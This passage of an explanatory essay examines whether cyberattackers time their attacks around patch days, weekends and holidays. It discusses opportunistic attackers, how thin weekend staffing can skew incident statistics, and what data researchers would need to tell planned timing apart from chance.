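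Patch days are four or five weeks apart, so an attack on the Wednesday after one can run for 27 or 34 days before the next regular fixes, compared with an average of about 15 for an attack on a random day. But the advantage shrinks if nobody notices the attack for weeks or the repair takes longer than a month, because the flaw would then have stayed unfixed past the next patch day anyway.

Malwarebytes gives no count of attacks by date, and there seems to be no official or academic one. Such a count would also have to separate attackers who save a secret flaw for Wednesday from those who learn of a flaw from Tuesday's fixes and attack people who have not installed them. Only the first group is choosing its moment, since the second attacks as soon as it can.

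The SharePoint attacks of 2025 don't fit the Wednesday pattern, because they began the day before the fixes came out. If the attackers had learned that a fix was coming, which nobody has proved, it made sense to strike before the flaw became less useful. A known patch day can therefore encourage attacks before it as well as after, and a researcher who looked only at the days after would miss the earlier attacks.

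### Attackers who strike whenever they can

Many attackers probably don't time their attacks. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* examined two million attack signatures to understand criminals who attack the whole internet rather than a chosen victim. Developing a new attack takes effort, so these criminals keep using old ones as long as those still make money. They add new attacks slowly and pick the easiest.

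eWeek's *Cyber-Attackers Speeding Up Exploits of Known Software Flaws* describes a 2012 study in which Symantec researchers found that attacks on some zero-days increased by a factor of up to 100,000 after the details became public. Kevin Haley of Symantec explained that sellers of ready-made attack kits add a flaw once it is well known, so every buyer can use it. A flaw's publication date may therefore affect the number of attacks much more than the day of the week does.

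Opportunism is compatible with Axelrod and Iliev's model, in which an attacker with constant stakes should strike at once. It can also produce a cluster of weekend incidents, so such a cluster doesn't prove planning. Suppose criminals make 100 attempts every day of the week, without timing any of them. Defenders stop 90% of them on weekdays but only 80% at weekends, when fewer people are at work. Then 50 attacks succeed from Monday to Friday and 40 succeed at the weekend. The weekend accounts for 44% of the successful attacks, although it is only 29% of the week.

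To rule this out, researchers would need to count blocked attempts as well as successful ones. If attempts also rise at weekends, thin staffing can't be the whole explanation. Researchers could also compare countries, since a gang that plans around American holidays should make more attempts on American companies over Thanksgiving, but not on Japanese ones. If attempts fall everywhere in the same week, the attackers may be taking time off.

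For ransomware, the dates of both the break-in and the strike would be especially useful. Suppose a gang needs five days to prepare. An opportunist who breaks in on a Monday strikes on Saturday, and one who breaks in on a Thursday strikes the following Tuesday. A gang that prefers weekends would strike on a Saturday in both cases, so after the Thursday break-in it would spend nine days inside the network instead of five. A change in the defenders' schedule would also be informative. If a company added weekend cover and attackers who knew about it moved to weeknights, the move would be hard to explain by luck.

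If attackers who ignore the calendar strike at weekends 29% of the time, a study would need only about 400 reliably dated attacks to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 35%. The public database that Farhang and Grossklags used rarely gave exact detection times, so researchers may need another source. Insurers and incident-response companies are more likely to have the dates because they see victims' logs as well as ransom notes.
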